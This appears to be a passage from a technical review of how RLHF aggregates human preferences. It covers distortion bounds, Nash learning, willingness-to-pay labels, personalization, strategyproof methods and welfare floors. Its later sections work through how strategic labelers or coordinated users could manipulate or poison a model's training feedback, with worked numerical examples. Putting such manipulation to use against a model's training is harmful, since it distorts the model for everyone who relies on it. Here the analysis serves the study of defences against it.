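(*β*/2) × (1 + *e*⁻ᵝ)/(1 − *e*⁻ᵝ),

however many people take part. This is about 1.08 when *β* is 1 and 2.34 when *β* is 4.6, and for larger values it is close to *β*/2.

The proof uses a small group with a strong wish and a large group with a weak one. Suppose *β* is 5 and there are a thousand possible answers. About 20% of people get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the others. The rest get nothing from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the others. When labelers compare the special answer with another, the minority chooses it 99% of the time and the majority 38%, so the special answer wins half of these comparisons. Everyone is indifferent between any two of the other answers, so those comparisons also split evenly.

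The data therefore look like coin tosses, whichever answer is special. A training method can do no better than choosing an answer at random, which will almost certainly miss the special one. The special answer has an average utility of about 0.2 and the others have 0.08, so people get about two-fifths of the utility they could have had.

More labelers would measure the share of choices each answer wins more precisely, but they would not show which answer has more total utility, because very different groups can produce the same share. In the example of 100 people with *β* = 5, A wins 52.6% of choices although B has the higher total utility. A hundred people who all preferred A by about 2.1 points out of 100 would produce the same percentage, and for them A would be the better answer. If the chance of choosing an answer rose linearly with the gap in utility, the share of choices would show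 which answer had more total utility.

Noise in people's choices helps here. If people always chose the answer they preferred, distortion would grow without limit as the number of possible answers increased, even under the best rule.

RLHF's distortion is higher than the unavoidable minimum. Without the penalty for moving away from the original model, the distortion is at least about *β* when *β* is large, and at most of the order of *β*². With the penalty, it can grow exponentially with *β*.

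The exponential result comes from a case where RLHF gives too much weight to a tiny minority. Suppose again that *β* is 5 and that people value three answers as follows.

| Answer | Utility for 97% of people | Utility for 3% of people | Average utility | Wins against the popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | – |
| Passable | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 3.2% |
| Niche | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 3.6% |

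Labelers mostly compare the niche and passable answers with the popular one. The niche answer beats the popular one slightly more often than the passable answer does, so it gets a higher score, although 71% of people would choose the passable answer over the niche one. If the original language model almost never produces the popular answer, the penalty stops training from making it common. Training then favors the niche answer over the passable one, even though the niche answer gives people less than a sixth of the average utility.

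This requires labelers to compare answers very different from those the model normally produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when labelers compare the model's normal answers.

### Nash learning from human feedback

One alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, does not use scores. The method searches for a way of answering, possibly with some randomness, that no permitted alternative beats in more than half of comparisons. Developers can approximate this by training the language model against earlier versions of itself.

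If one answer beats every other, Nash learning always gives that answer. In the example with three ranked answers, this is *a*. If majority preferences form a cycle, as in the earlier example with three equal groups, Nash learning gives each answer a third of the time. In the example with the popular and niche answers, it would choose the passable answer over the niche one, because it compares the two directly.

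Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion of Nash learning exactly matches the unavoidable minimum, with or without the penalty. This doesn't mean that Nash learning protects minorities with strong wishes. When there are only two answers, it always gives the one that wins more than half of the choices. In the example of 100 people with *β* = 5, that is A, so B's ten supporters never get the answer they want. Average utility is 49.5 points with A and would be 50.5 with B. The ratio is only 1.02, so a method can have a good worst-case average and still let the majority win every case this close.

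### Asking the same person more than once

The limit on distortion applies when each person makes one comparison, or when the rule pools all choices. Looking at how consistently each person chooses should therefore help. At *β* = 5, one of the sixty who is given the same choice twice will switch answers 47% of the time, compared with 6% for one of the ten.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, studied how many repeated comparisons each person must make to rank language models by average utility. The number grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between two models, and they proved that no method can improve on this rate. Making the difference ten times smaller therefore adds only a fixed number of comparisons per person.

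Two of their methods rest on counting streaks. If a person chooses A with probability *p* and B with probability *q*, the gap between that person's utilities is

(1/*β*) × [(*p* − *q*) + (*p*² − *q*²)/2 + (*p*³ − *q*³)/3 + …].

Here *p*³ is the chance of choosing A three times in a row. A developer who knows *β* can estimate each term by checking how often such streaks occur and then add up the gaps. Long streaks distinguish a very strong preference from a fairly strong one.

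Even with logarithmic growth, each person may still have to make many comparisons. In the example of 100 people at *β* = 5, if everyone answers equally often and the developer adds up the terms that these answers allow, B comes out ahead on average only after each person has compared A and B 19 times. Aiyer and Shao lower the average number of comparisons by choosing at random how many times each person answers, so that most people answer once or twice and a few answer many times. In one set of simulations, this took an average of at most 2.24 comparisons for each person and task.

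Existing data rarely include the same person making the same comparison more than once. Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous language models, had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. That is an average of fewer than three votes each, and these were spread over different prompts. Measuring strength of preference by how consistently a person chooses also assumes that each choice is independent of the earlier ones. A person who remembers choosing A will probably choose it again to be consistent, which would make a weak preference look strong.

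Developers could also look for indirect signs of strength. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models to use signals such as how quickly people respond, and found that the models then needed less data. For language models, the signal was how much labelers agreed. Agreement helps find clear cases, but it measures how many people prefer an answer, so it can't identify a small group that cares a lot.

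### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers directly how much they cared. They note that training involves trade-offs between prompts. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, and another has slightly better wording on two other prompts, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the first is far better overall.

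No training method that uses only choices between answers can always find the best available language model. Suppose two models differ on two prompts, and each model gives the better answer on one prompt. Two developers might agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their labelers would record identical choices, so any method would return the same model to both developers, and one developer would get the model that is worse by their own priorities.

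To supply the missing information, five labelers said how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one in over 25,000 pairs. This took them roughly 6–10% longer than only choosing the better answer. Whitfill and Slocum then trained one language model on the amounts and another on the choices. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

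On new pairs, the model trained on amounts predicted willingness to pay with 55.92% less squared error than the model trained on choices. Part of this advantage is expected, since only the first model was trained on such amounts. A more independent test used pairs of language models that differed on just three prompts, so that labelers could say which model they preferred overall. Training on amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on amounts was right 92% of the time.

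A full training run produced smaller differences on most measures:

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer on new pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

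The model trained on amounts was right about as often overall, but it did better on the pairs that labelers thought important and worse on matters of style. One would expect this if the amounts contain real information about strength of preference.

The results are less informative about disagreements between people, because Whitfill and Slocum assume that training should serve the preferences of a single developer and state that they are not trying to combine the preferences of many. Labelers estimate how much each improvement matters to that developer. Whitfill and Slocum then divide each labeler's figures by that labeler's standard deviation to put them on a common scale. This makes sense if the labelers differ only in how they use dollars. If the labelers were members of the public with their own interests, this would be the equal-variance normalisation described earlier, and someone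 who cared more about every issue would get no extra influence.

The labelers also never had to pay the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum say that real payments would be ideal but used stated amounts for simplicity. A hired labeler has little reason to lie about how much a better explanation of data structures is worth to them, but someone who wanted a chatbot to favour their side of a political dispute could exaggerate freely if they didn't have to pay.

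### Giving different groups different answers

All these methods are used to find one way of answering that suits everybody. But a chatbot often has information about the person using it, from their settings or earlier conversations, and can adapt its answers to them. In the example of 100 people, giving A to the sixty and B to the ten would bring total utility to 5,650 points, compared with 5,050 if everyone got B.

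Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method for doing this with overlapping groups, such as older people and coffee experts. It needs only one comparison per person. For each group, it learns a mixture of answers that does well in comparisons within that group, and someone in several groups gets a weighted combination of those groups' mixtures. Every group, however small, gets the same distortion guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, provided there are enough comparisons from its members.

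A test of the method used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, both as utilities and to simulate each person's choice. It covered the whole population and five groups within it, defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. For each group, the test divided the average utility from the single mixture that suited the group best by the average utility the group got. In the group that did worst, this ratio averaged 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with Nash learning.

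Serving all four coffees equally often, with no training, gave 1.12. Nash learning raised the population's average utility but left some groups worse off than if nobody had collected any preferences. The new method left no group worse off in this way, although its advantage over the untrained mixture was small. A second test used six answers to the question of why the sky is blue, with ratings generated by a language model. The figures were 1.07 for the new method, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for the untrained mixture.

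The method helps only if group membership is related to what people want. If B's ten supporters are spread evenly over all the groups, A's supporters outnumber them six to one in each, and B loses in every group. Brodkey and colleagues proved that no method can improve on the earlier limit in the worst case, when group membership is unrelated to preferences.

Personalization helps only where people don't have to share one outcome. One person can drink dark roast while another drinks light roast, and a chatbot can explain the sky differently to a child and a physicist. But if ten people are terrified that a chatbot will help someone make a weapon, refusing only their own requests doesn't protect them. Here, as with rules about spreading propaganda or revealing private information about others, a single policy has to apply to everyone, so the conflict between strong and weak wishes remains.

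### Public input on an AI's rules

Some developers ask the public about general rules instead of individual answers. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) invited people to propose principles for a language model and to vote "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" on each other's. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, because the principles that most participants choose would govern the model.

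Such votes carry no information about strength of preference. The noise in labelers' choices preserves some of this information, but participants here vote once on each statement and have little reason to vote at random.

Rankings contain a little more information, but they show only order. In *AI Risk Prioritization*, an exercise that the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) ran with OpenAI in 2023, 1,000 Americans ranked statements about what would make AI safe for the public.

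In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a series of prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave, and found that the two agreed about 80% of the time. Participants also explained their choices in writing, which could show that someone cared a great deal. But OpenAI concentrated on preferences that were common across the group, and left disagreements between participants for later work. It also acknowledged that people had judged each behaviour in isolation.

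Asking people to make such trade-offs would recover some of the lost information. For example, each participant could receive one bonus vote to add to the principle they cared about most, as in Casella and Gelman's scheme for referendums.

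## Strategic labelers and the price of preventing manipulation

RLHF treats labelers' choices as evidence of what they want. But a labeler who cares how the finished model behaves may choose whichever answer pushes the model in the direction they want, even if they prefer the other answer. Researchers have designed training methods that remove this incentive, but most of these methods do so by ignoring how much people care.

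### How a labeler can exaggerate

RLHF doesn't ask labelers how much they care, but they can exaggerate anyway. People with weak preferences tend to choose inconsistently, so a labeler who always takes the same side appears to care a lot.

Suppose B's ten supporters in the example of 100 people have a true gap of 40, which makes A the better option. If everyone makes one choice and labelers are very unreliable (*β* = 1), A should get about 50.5 of the 100 choices. An honest supporter of B chooses B only 60% of the time. If two of the ten always choose B, B's expected share rises to 50.3 and B wins. A's supporters could do the same, and each would add even more to A's share, because an honest supporter of A chooses A only 52.5% of the time.

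Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that this problem is general when developers pool everyone's choices without tracking who made them. If labels are noisy, any labeler gains by answering as if they cared more than they do, and always gains more by exaggerating further.

### One labeler against the rest

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied methods that keep each labeler's choices separate. In their model, *k* labelers each compare *n* pairs of answers. Answers have features, such as accuracy or length, and each labeler gives every feature a positive or negative weight. A labeler's utility from an answer is the weighted sum of its features. Labelers can choose according to their true weights or pretend to have others. The developer wants the AI system to answer in the way that gives labelers the highest average utility.

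One existing method estimates how much weight each person gives to each feature of an answer, then picks the answer with the highest total utility. Suppose answer *a* has ½ unit of each of two features, and answer *b* has ¾ unit of the first and none of the second. Ann cares only about the first feature and Bob only about the second, each with a weight of 1. The method picks *a*, which gives each of them a utility of ½. But if Ann pretends to dislike the second feature as much as she likes the first, her estimated utility from *a* falls to 0. The estimated totals are then ½ for *a* and ¾ for *b*, so the method picks *b* and Ann gets ¾ instead of ½.

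A single labeler can do far more damage than this. The following numbers illustrate the proof. A hundred labelers give accuracy a weight of 1 and care about nothing else. One more labeler cares only about promoting a certain brand, also with a weight of 1. The model can give one of two answers:

| | Accuracy | Promotion | Flowery style | True total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 99 |
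| Flowery answer | 0 | 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.1 |

If the last labeler claims to give flowery style a weight of 100, the flowery answer wins by 99.5 to 99. Total utility falls by 99.9%, and the labeler gains a tenth of a point. An equally large claim about the brand would have added only 10 points, so the labeler does better to lie about a feature that nobody cares about.

Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that the loss can be arbitrarily close to 100%. Their example only works if one labeler can claim as much weight as everyone else combined. If the hundred had cared about accuracy as much as the scale allowed, one person could not have outweighed them.

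### The limit on every strategyproof method

Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with *k* labelers can achieve no more than 1/*k* of the best possible average utility, however much data it has. With 100 labelers, that is 1%.

The proof treats training on a single prompt as an election in which each possible answer is a candidate. Each labeler gets a utility of 1 from their favourite answer, slightly less than 1 from their second choice and almost nothing from the rest. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if the rule doesn't use chance, either it has a dictator or only two answers can ever win.

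Suppose one of *k* labelers is a dictator, and everyone else ranks the dictator's favourite answer last and the dictator's second choice first. The favourite wins and gives a total utility of 1, while the second choice would have given almost *k*. If the rule instead allows only two answers to win, everyone might prefer the same third answer and get almost nothing.

Adding randomness doesn't avoid the limit. Suppose 100 labelers all have different favourites but share a second choice worth 0.99 to each, for a total utility of 99. A rule that picks a random labeler's favourite never chooses this compromise, and gets a total of about 1. A rule that draws two answers at random and holds a vote between them might choose the compromise, but with thousands of possible answers it will hardly ever draw it.

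The theorem therefore shows how badly a strategyproof method can miss a compromise. It doesn't apply when there are only two answers. Majority rule is then strategyproof, and in the original example of 100 people, where B's ten supporters have a gap of 70, it lowers average utility by only one point.

### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues can do better than this limit by assuming that the model can vary each feature independently. It could, for example, become warmer without becoming longer or less accurate. Their method has three steps:

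1. Estimate each labeler's weight on every feature, with a range of uncertainty.
2. Find the median weight on each feature.
3. Choose the way of answering that does best if the medians are as unfavourable as the uncertainty allows.

If the median weight on warmth is clearly positive, the model becomes as warm as possible, and if it is clearly negative, as cold as possible. A labeler who likes warmth can't turn a negative median positive by claiming to like it more, because their weight is already above the median. Claiming to dislike warmth could only make the model colder.

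If the developer knew everyone's reported weights exactly, honesty would always be a labeler's best strategy. In practice, errors in the estimates can change the sign of a median, so a lie might still help slightly. The most a labeler can expect to gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. The comparisons must also cover the full range of ways the model might learn to answer.

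The bound on lost welfare has two parts. One is proportional to 1/√*k*, where *k* is the number of labelers, so it shrinks as labelers are added. The other comes from estimation errors and is proportional to *k*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons from each labeler. If the number of labelers doubles, each must therefore provide four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing.

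The first part relies on the median being close to the average when there are many labelers. That is reasonable if people's weights are spread symmetrically around the average, but not if a few people care much more than the rest. In the example of 100 people, the median person prefers A by 10 points, but the average preference is for B by 1 point. The median method picks A, and would still do so with a million people in the same proportions, because it is in effect a majority vote on each feature.

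### Voting by issues

Wojtowicz and colleagues ask how a developer should combine the preferences that people report, leaving aside the problem of estimating preferences. They imagine a model that will face many questions, each with two possible answers. They measure a person's welfare by how much better or worse the model's answers are for that person than deciding every question by coin toss.

Under voting by issues, the developer counts only which answer each person prefers on each question. The model might then give the majority's answer, or give each answer in proportion to its votes. The rule must follow a unanimous vote, and an extra vote for an answer must never make that answer less likely.

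Every rule of this kind is strategyproof. A person's welfare is the sum of their gains and losses on the separate questions, and on each question they can do no better than vote for the answer they prefer. They can't exaggerate how strongly they prefer it, because the votes don't record strength.

Counting only directions is enough to make a rule strategyproof, but Wojtowicz and colleagues don't show that it is necessary. With several questions, a developer could also let people trade influence on one for influence on another. Suppose the model starts at 50% on each of two questions. Each person can shift both probabilities, but the squares of their two shifts can't add up to more than a fixed amount. As with quadratic voting credits, someone with gaps of 60 and 80 does best to shift the probabilities in the ratio 6 to 8, whatever anyone else does.

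This rule is strategyproof and responds to relative strength, but it doesn't always follow unanimous wishes. Suppose the limits let everyone together move one question by at most 50 percentage points. If everyone prefers the same answers to two questions, with gaps of 60 and 80, the model gives those answers only 80% and 90% of the time.

### Pooled RLHF as a randomly drawn labeler

A random dictatorship picks one person at random and answers every question as that person would like. It is strategyproof, because a person's report matters only if they are picked, and then they get what they asked for. Drawing a new person for each question leaves everyone's expected welfare unchanged. Wojtowicz and colleagues showed that a single model can match this expected welfare, exactly or as closely as one likes, by varying its answers.

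Pooled RLHF can behave much like picking a labeler at random and copying their choice. If 75% of choices favour A, the reward model learns to predict that share, and a language model that follows those predictions gives A 75% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that the two methods have the same effect on everyone's welfare when the training questions match those the model later faces.

If labelers almost always choose the answer they prefer, their choices show which answer they prefer but not how strongly, so pooled RLHF becomes a form of voting by issues and is strategyproof. If each labeler also provides the same share of the labels on every question, pooled RLHF becomes a random dictatorship.

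In real training, developers usually optimise harder than this, so the model concentrates on the answers with the highest scores. When there are many possible answers, labelers can then gain just by lying about which answer they prefer. In Moulin's example with 26 voters, eight people could make *a* win by falsely ranking *b* last, and labelers could do the same by choosing *c* over *b*.

Labelers are also less consistent than the result requires. When people in a study of kidney allocation saw the same choice again, they changed their answer 6.9% of the time, according to Wojtowicz and colleagues. Judgements about values may be less stable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found systematic inconsistency in two RLHF datasets. Removing the most inconsistent labelers reversed the majority's judgement about harm for 18.6% of prompts.

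Such a filter could make manipulation easier. Honest people with weak preferences look inconsistent, so the filter may remove them, while someone who always pushes in the same direction looks reliable.

If people can choose which questions to label, a small group can also gain influence on a topic without lying, by labeling it more often than others do. Suppose everyone with a preference chooses the answer they prefer, and indifferent people toss a coin. If B's ten supporters each label the question seven times and the other 90 people label it once, B gets 85 of the 160 labels on average. The proof that random dictatorship is strategyproof depends on people being unable to change their own weight in this way.

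### Why the two papers agree

Kleine Buening and colleagues found that existing RLHF methods are open to manipulation, while Wojtowicz and colleagues found that pooled RLHF can be strategyproof. The difference is whether labelers can misrepresent how strongly they prefer an option. The methods studied in the first paper use estimates of how much each labeler cares. The second paper's positive result requires choices that reveal only which option a labeler prefers. The paper also finds that labelers benefit from exaggerating when labels are noisy.

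The 1/*k* limit is also compatible with voting by issues, which includes majority rule on each question and many other strategyproof rules, because the limit comes from theorems that allow people to rank the possible outcomes in any order. For a model that answers ten yes-or-no questions, the outcomes are the 1,024 possible combinations of answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that people value these combinations by adding up their gaps on the ten questions. Someone who prefers "yes" on the first question therefore prefers it whatever the other answers are, which rules out many of the rankings that the theorems allow.

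The median method relies on a similar separation, with features in place of questions.

| | Kleine Buening and colleagues | Wojtowicz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people report | Noisy choices between answers | Their weights on features |
| What the method combines | Estimated weights, by taking the median on each feature | Preferred answers, by voting on each question |
| Main assumptions | The model can vary features independently, and medians are close to averages | Utility adds up across questions, and the developer knows which questions will arise |
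| Protection against lying | Approximate, improving with more data | Exact if the method uses only directions |

### What this costs a small group with strong wishes

In the example of 100 people, a random dictatorship has a 60% chance of picking a supporter of A, a 10% chance of picking a supporter of B, and a 30% chance of picking someone indifferent, who tosses a coin. A therefore wins 75% of the time.

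| Method | Chance of B | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sum rule with honest reports | 100% | 50.5 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50 |
| Random dictatorship | 25% | 49.75 |
| Majority rule | 0% | 49.5 |

Both strategyproof methods that use people's reports do worse than a coin toss. B's only advantage is how much its supporters care. The central trade-off is that using this information gives people a reason to exaggerate, while methods that ignore it usually pick A.

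Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that the ratio of the best possible welfare to the welfare under a random dictatorship has no upper limit. The worst case is a small group with a strong preference facing a large majority with a weak one. Suppose one person wants "yes" on two questions, with gaps of 101 and 99. A hundred others want "no" on both, each with a gap of 1. The sum rule picks "yes" on the first question and "no" on the second, each by a single point. A random dictatorship nearly always picks "no" on both. Its loss on the first question, compared with tossing coins, exactly cancels its gain on the second, so it achieves none of the possible improvement over coin tosses.

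The ratio is infinite here, but the 101 people lose only one point of total welfare. The loss can also be large. If ten people prefer B by 100 points each and ninety prefer A by 1 point each, B is better by 910 points in total, but a random dictatorship picks A 90% of the time, so the expected loss is 819 points.

### How large the loss was in four datasets

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the loss using people's choices about language models' answers, kidney allocation, charitable food distribution and trolley problems. The majority margin in the table is the difference between the shares of people on the larger and smaller sides of a question, averaged across questions. The loss is the share of the best possible improvement over a coin toss that a random dictatorship fails to achieve.

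| Dataset | Average majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Language models' answers | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 41 points | 41.8% |

The worst case didn't arise in any of the datasets. In the kidney and food datasets, people mostly wanted the same things and disagreed about how much they mattered. The losses were larger where people were more evenly divided. Even so, preventing lies meant losing between a sixth and two-fifths of the possible improvement, which is a substantial loss.

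The results may also understate the problem. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated each person's weights from their choices, so they measured strength partly by consistency. They could miss someone who cared a great deal but answered inconsistently because the questions were difficult. Most participants also judged cases that wouldn't affect them. People waiting for a kidney might have much stronger preferences about who gets one.

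### Limiting how much anyone can lose

A developer could instead maximise total welfare subject to a welfare floor, a level below which no individual's welfare may fall. Wojtowicz and colleagues usually measure this level relative to the coin toss.

Suppose nobody in the example of 100 people may lose more than 2 points compared with a coin toss. If the model always chose B, each of A's sixty supporters would lose 5 points, so this floor limits B to 70% of the time. Average utility is then 50.2. The floor has the same effect as multiplying the weight of A's supporters by about 1.17. Their 600 points become 700, which matches the total for B's supporters, and the model can settle the tie by mixing answers.

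A limit of 5 points would let the model choose B every time but A at most 57% of the time, because each of B's supporters loses much more under A than A's supporters lose under B. The limit would protect B's supporters even if there were only five of them and they lost under the sum rule. A floor measured in points therefore gives the most protection to people with strong preferences.

Developers can define the floor in other ways:

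- **No loss.** Nobody may do worse than under a coin toss. If there is only one question and people disagree about it, the model has to toss a coin. With more questions, someone can lose on one and make up for it on another.
- **A share of each person's best result.** Nobody may lose more than, say, 5% of the most they could gain. With one disputed question, each answer must then have a probability between 47.5% and 52.5%, however much anyone cares.
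- **Max-min.** The developer makes the worst-off person's welfare as high as possible, and then maximises total welfare without lowering that minimum.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested floors on 2,387 people who had compared language models' answers. Maximising total welfare, pooled RLHF and random dictatorship each left some of these people worse off than a coin toss would. Floors limited these losses, but stricter floors lowered average welfare more. Most of this drop came from protecting a few people. Including one of them made everyone else worse off, because the model had to move away from what the others wanted.

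A developer worried about this could limit how much accommodating one person may harm everyone else. Such a limit reduces that person's relative influence, whereas a floor increases it. The developer could also ask people to accept personal losses when the group gains enough. In the example of 100 people, A's supporters would accept B over a coin toss only if they cared ten times as much about the average gain as about their own loss.

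Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets such limits has considerable power. They add that pooled RLHF already distributes influence through the choice of labelers, although less visibly.

### Gaming a floor

A floor that depends on what people say they care about gives them a new reason to lie. Wojtowicz and colleagues don't show that floors are strategyproof. With a limit of 5 points, B wins outright if everyone is honest. But suppose one of A's sixty supporters claims a gap of 100 instead of 10. To keep this person's reported loss within 5 points, the model can choose B at most 55% of the time. The lie gains this supporter 4.5 points and lowers average utility from 50.5 to 50.05.

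The same lie would fail under the sum rule, since A's total would rise only to 690, against 700 for B. A floor can be easier to exploit than the rule it is meant to improve, because it responds to one person's claimed loss.

Kleine Buening and colleagues found the same weakness in MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the utility of the worst-off labeler. Suppose that Ann and Bob face the same two answers as in the earlier example, but Bob now gives each feature a weight of ½. If both are honest, the method picks *a*, which is worth ½ to each of them. If Ann pretends to dislike the second feature, *a* appears to be worth nothing to her, so the method picks *b*. Ann then gets ¾ and Bob gets ⅜, which leaves the worst-off labeler with less than if both had been honest.

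If the floor is a share of each person's best result, people can't get more protection from it by multiplying all their gaps. But the model still maximises total reported welfare subject to the floor, so exaggeration can change the result. With a 5% limit and one disputed question, two of A's supporters could cut B's share from 52.5% to 47.5% by each claiming a gap of 100. People can also lie about which questions matter to them. Someone who loses on one question and wins on nine others can claim to care only about the first, and the floor will then protect them on that question.

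A developer could base floors on facts that others can check, such as whether the model reveals a person's home address. People couldn't get more protection by exaggerating, but the floor would then work like a right and wouldn't depend on how much a particular person cares.

### Paying for honest answers

Payments could let a method take strength of preference into account while discouraging lies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes training methods based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which participants pay for the effect of their reports on others. In RLHF, this effect is the change in everyone else's welfare when the developer includes one person's data. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to calculate that change.

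Developers normally pay labelers, but under a payment scheme a labeler whose choices changed the model would owe money. The developer would also have to express everyone's gains and losses in dollars, and colluding labelers could still avoid paying. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payment schemes impractical in many applications.

Peer prediction is a cheaper approach that pays labelers according to how their answers relate to other people's. This is useful because, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out, labelers can legitimately disagree, so there is usually no correct answer to check against.

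The simplest version pays people for agreeing, which gives a minority a reason to hide its preference. Suppose the seventy people with a preference in the example each earn a dollar if their answer matches that of another of the seventy, chosen at random. If the others are honest, a supporter of B has a 13% chance of matching by answering B and an 87% chance by answering A.

A more sophisticated method, Bayesian truth serum, also asks people to predict how others will answer, and rewards answers that are more common than predicted. If people expect 5% to choose B and 14% do, choosing B earns a bonus. Such methods often assume that people start with the same beliefs about what others are likely to think. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, notes that people's life experiences differ, which makes this assumption doubtful.

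A labeler's incentive to be honest also depends on how scores are converted into payment. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out that honesty may give the highest average score without giving the highest expected reward. For example, if only scores above a threshold earn a bonus, a labeler may prefer a strategy with a lower average score but a better chance of passing the threshold. Their method avoids this problem when there are two possible answers, as in a comparison between two responses.

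Peer prediction mainly gives careless labelers a reason to try. It is less effective against labelers who care how the finished model behaves, because a $5 bonus for honesty won't stop someone from lying if they would gain $100 by changing that behavior.

Some methods reward people with influence instead of money. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes adjusting workers' weights over time, because paying mobile users for every query is expensive. Workers who expect to keep contributing then have a reason to protect their reputation. But if the developer judges reliability by agreement with others, people with unusual preferences will lose influence even when they are honest.

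### Manipulation of real models

Kleine Buening and colleagues, and Wojtowicz and colleagues, show what strategic labelers could do, but neither paper documents a small group changing a deployed model through its feedback. Hired labelers often have little stake in the result, so the risk of manipulation is probably greater when developers train on ratings from ordinary users, who may care about a topic, organise with others and open several accounts.

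*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a way to check such users. The developer shows them answers from two models, one known to be better than the other, and gives less weight to users whose choices suggest poor judgement. This should catch people who click at random, but is less likely to catch someone who answers carefully on every topic except the one they want to influence.

Other researchers assume that an attacker controls some fraction of the feedback and try to limit the damage. The developer doesn't need to know why anyone is lying. But this approach works best when false answers are rare, and they may not be if the method rewards exaggeration.
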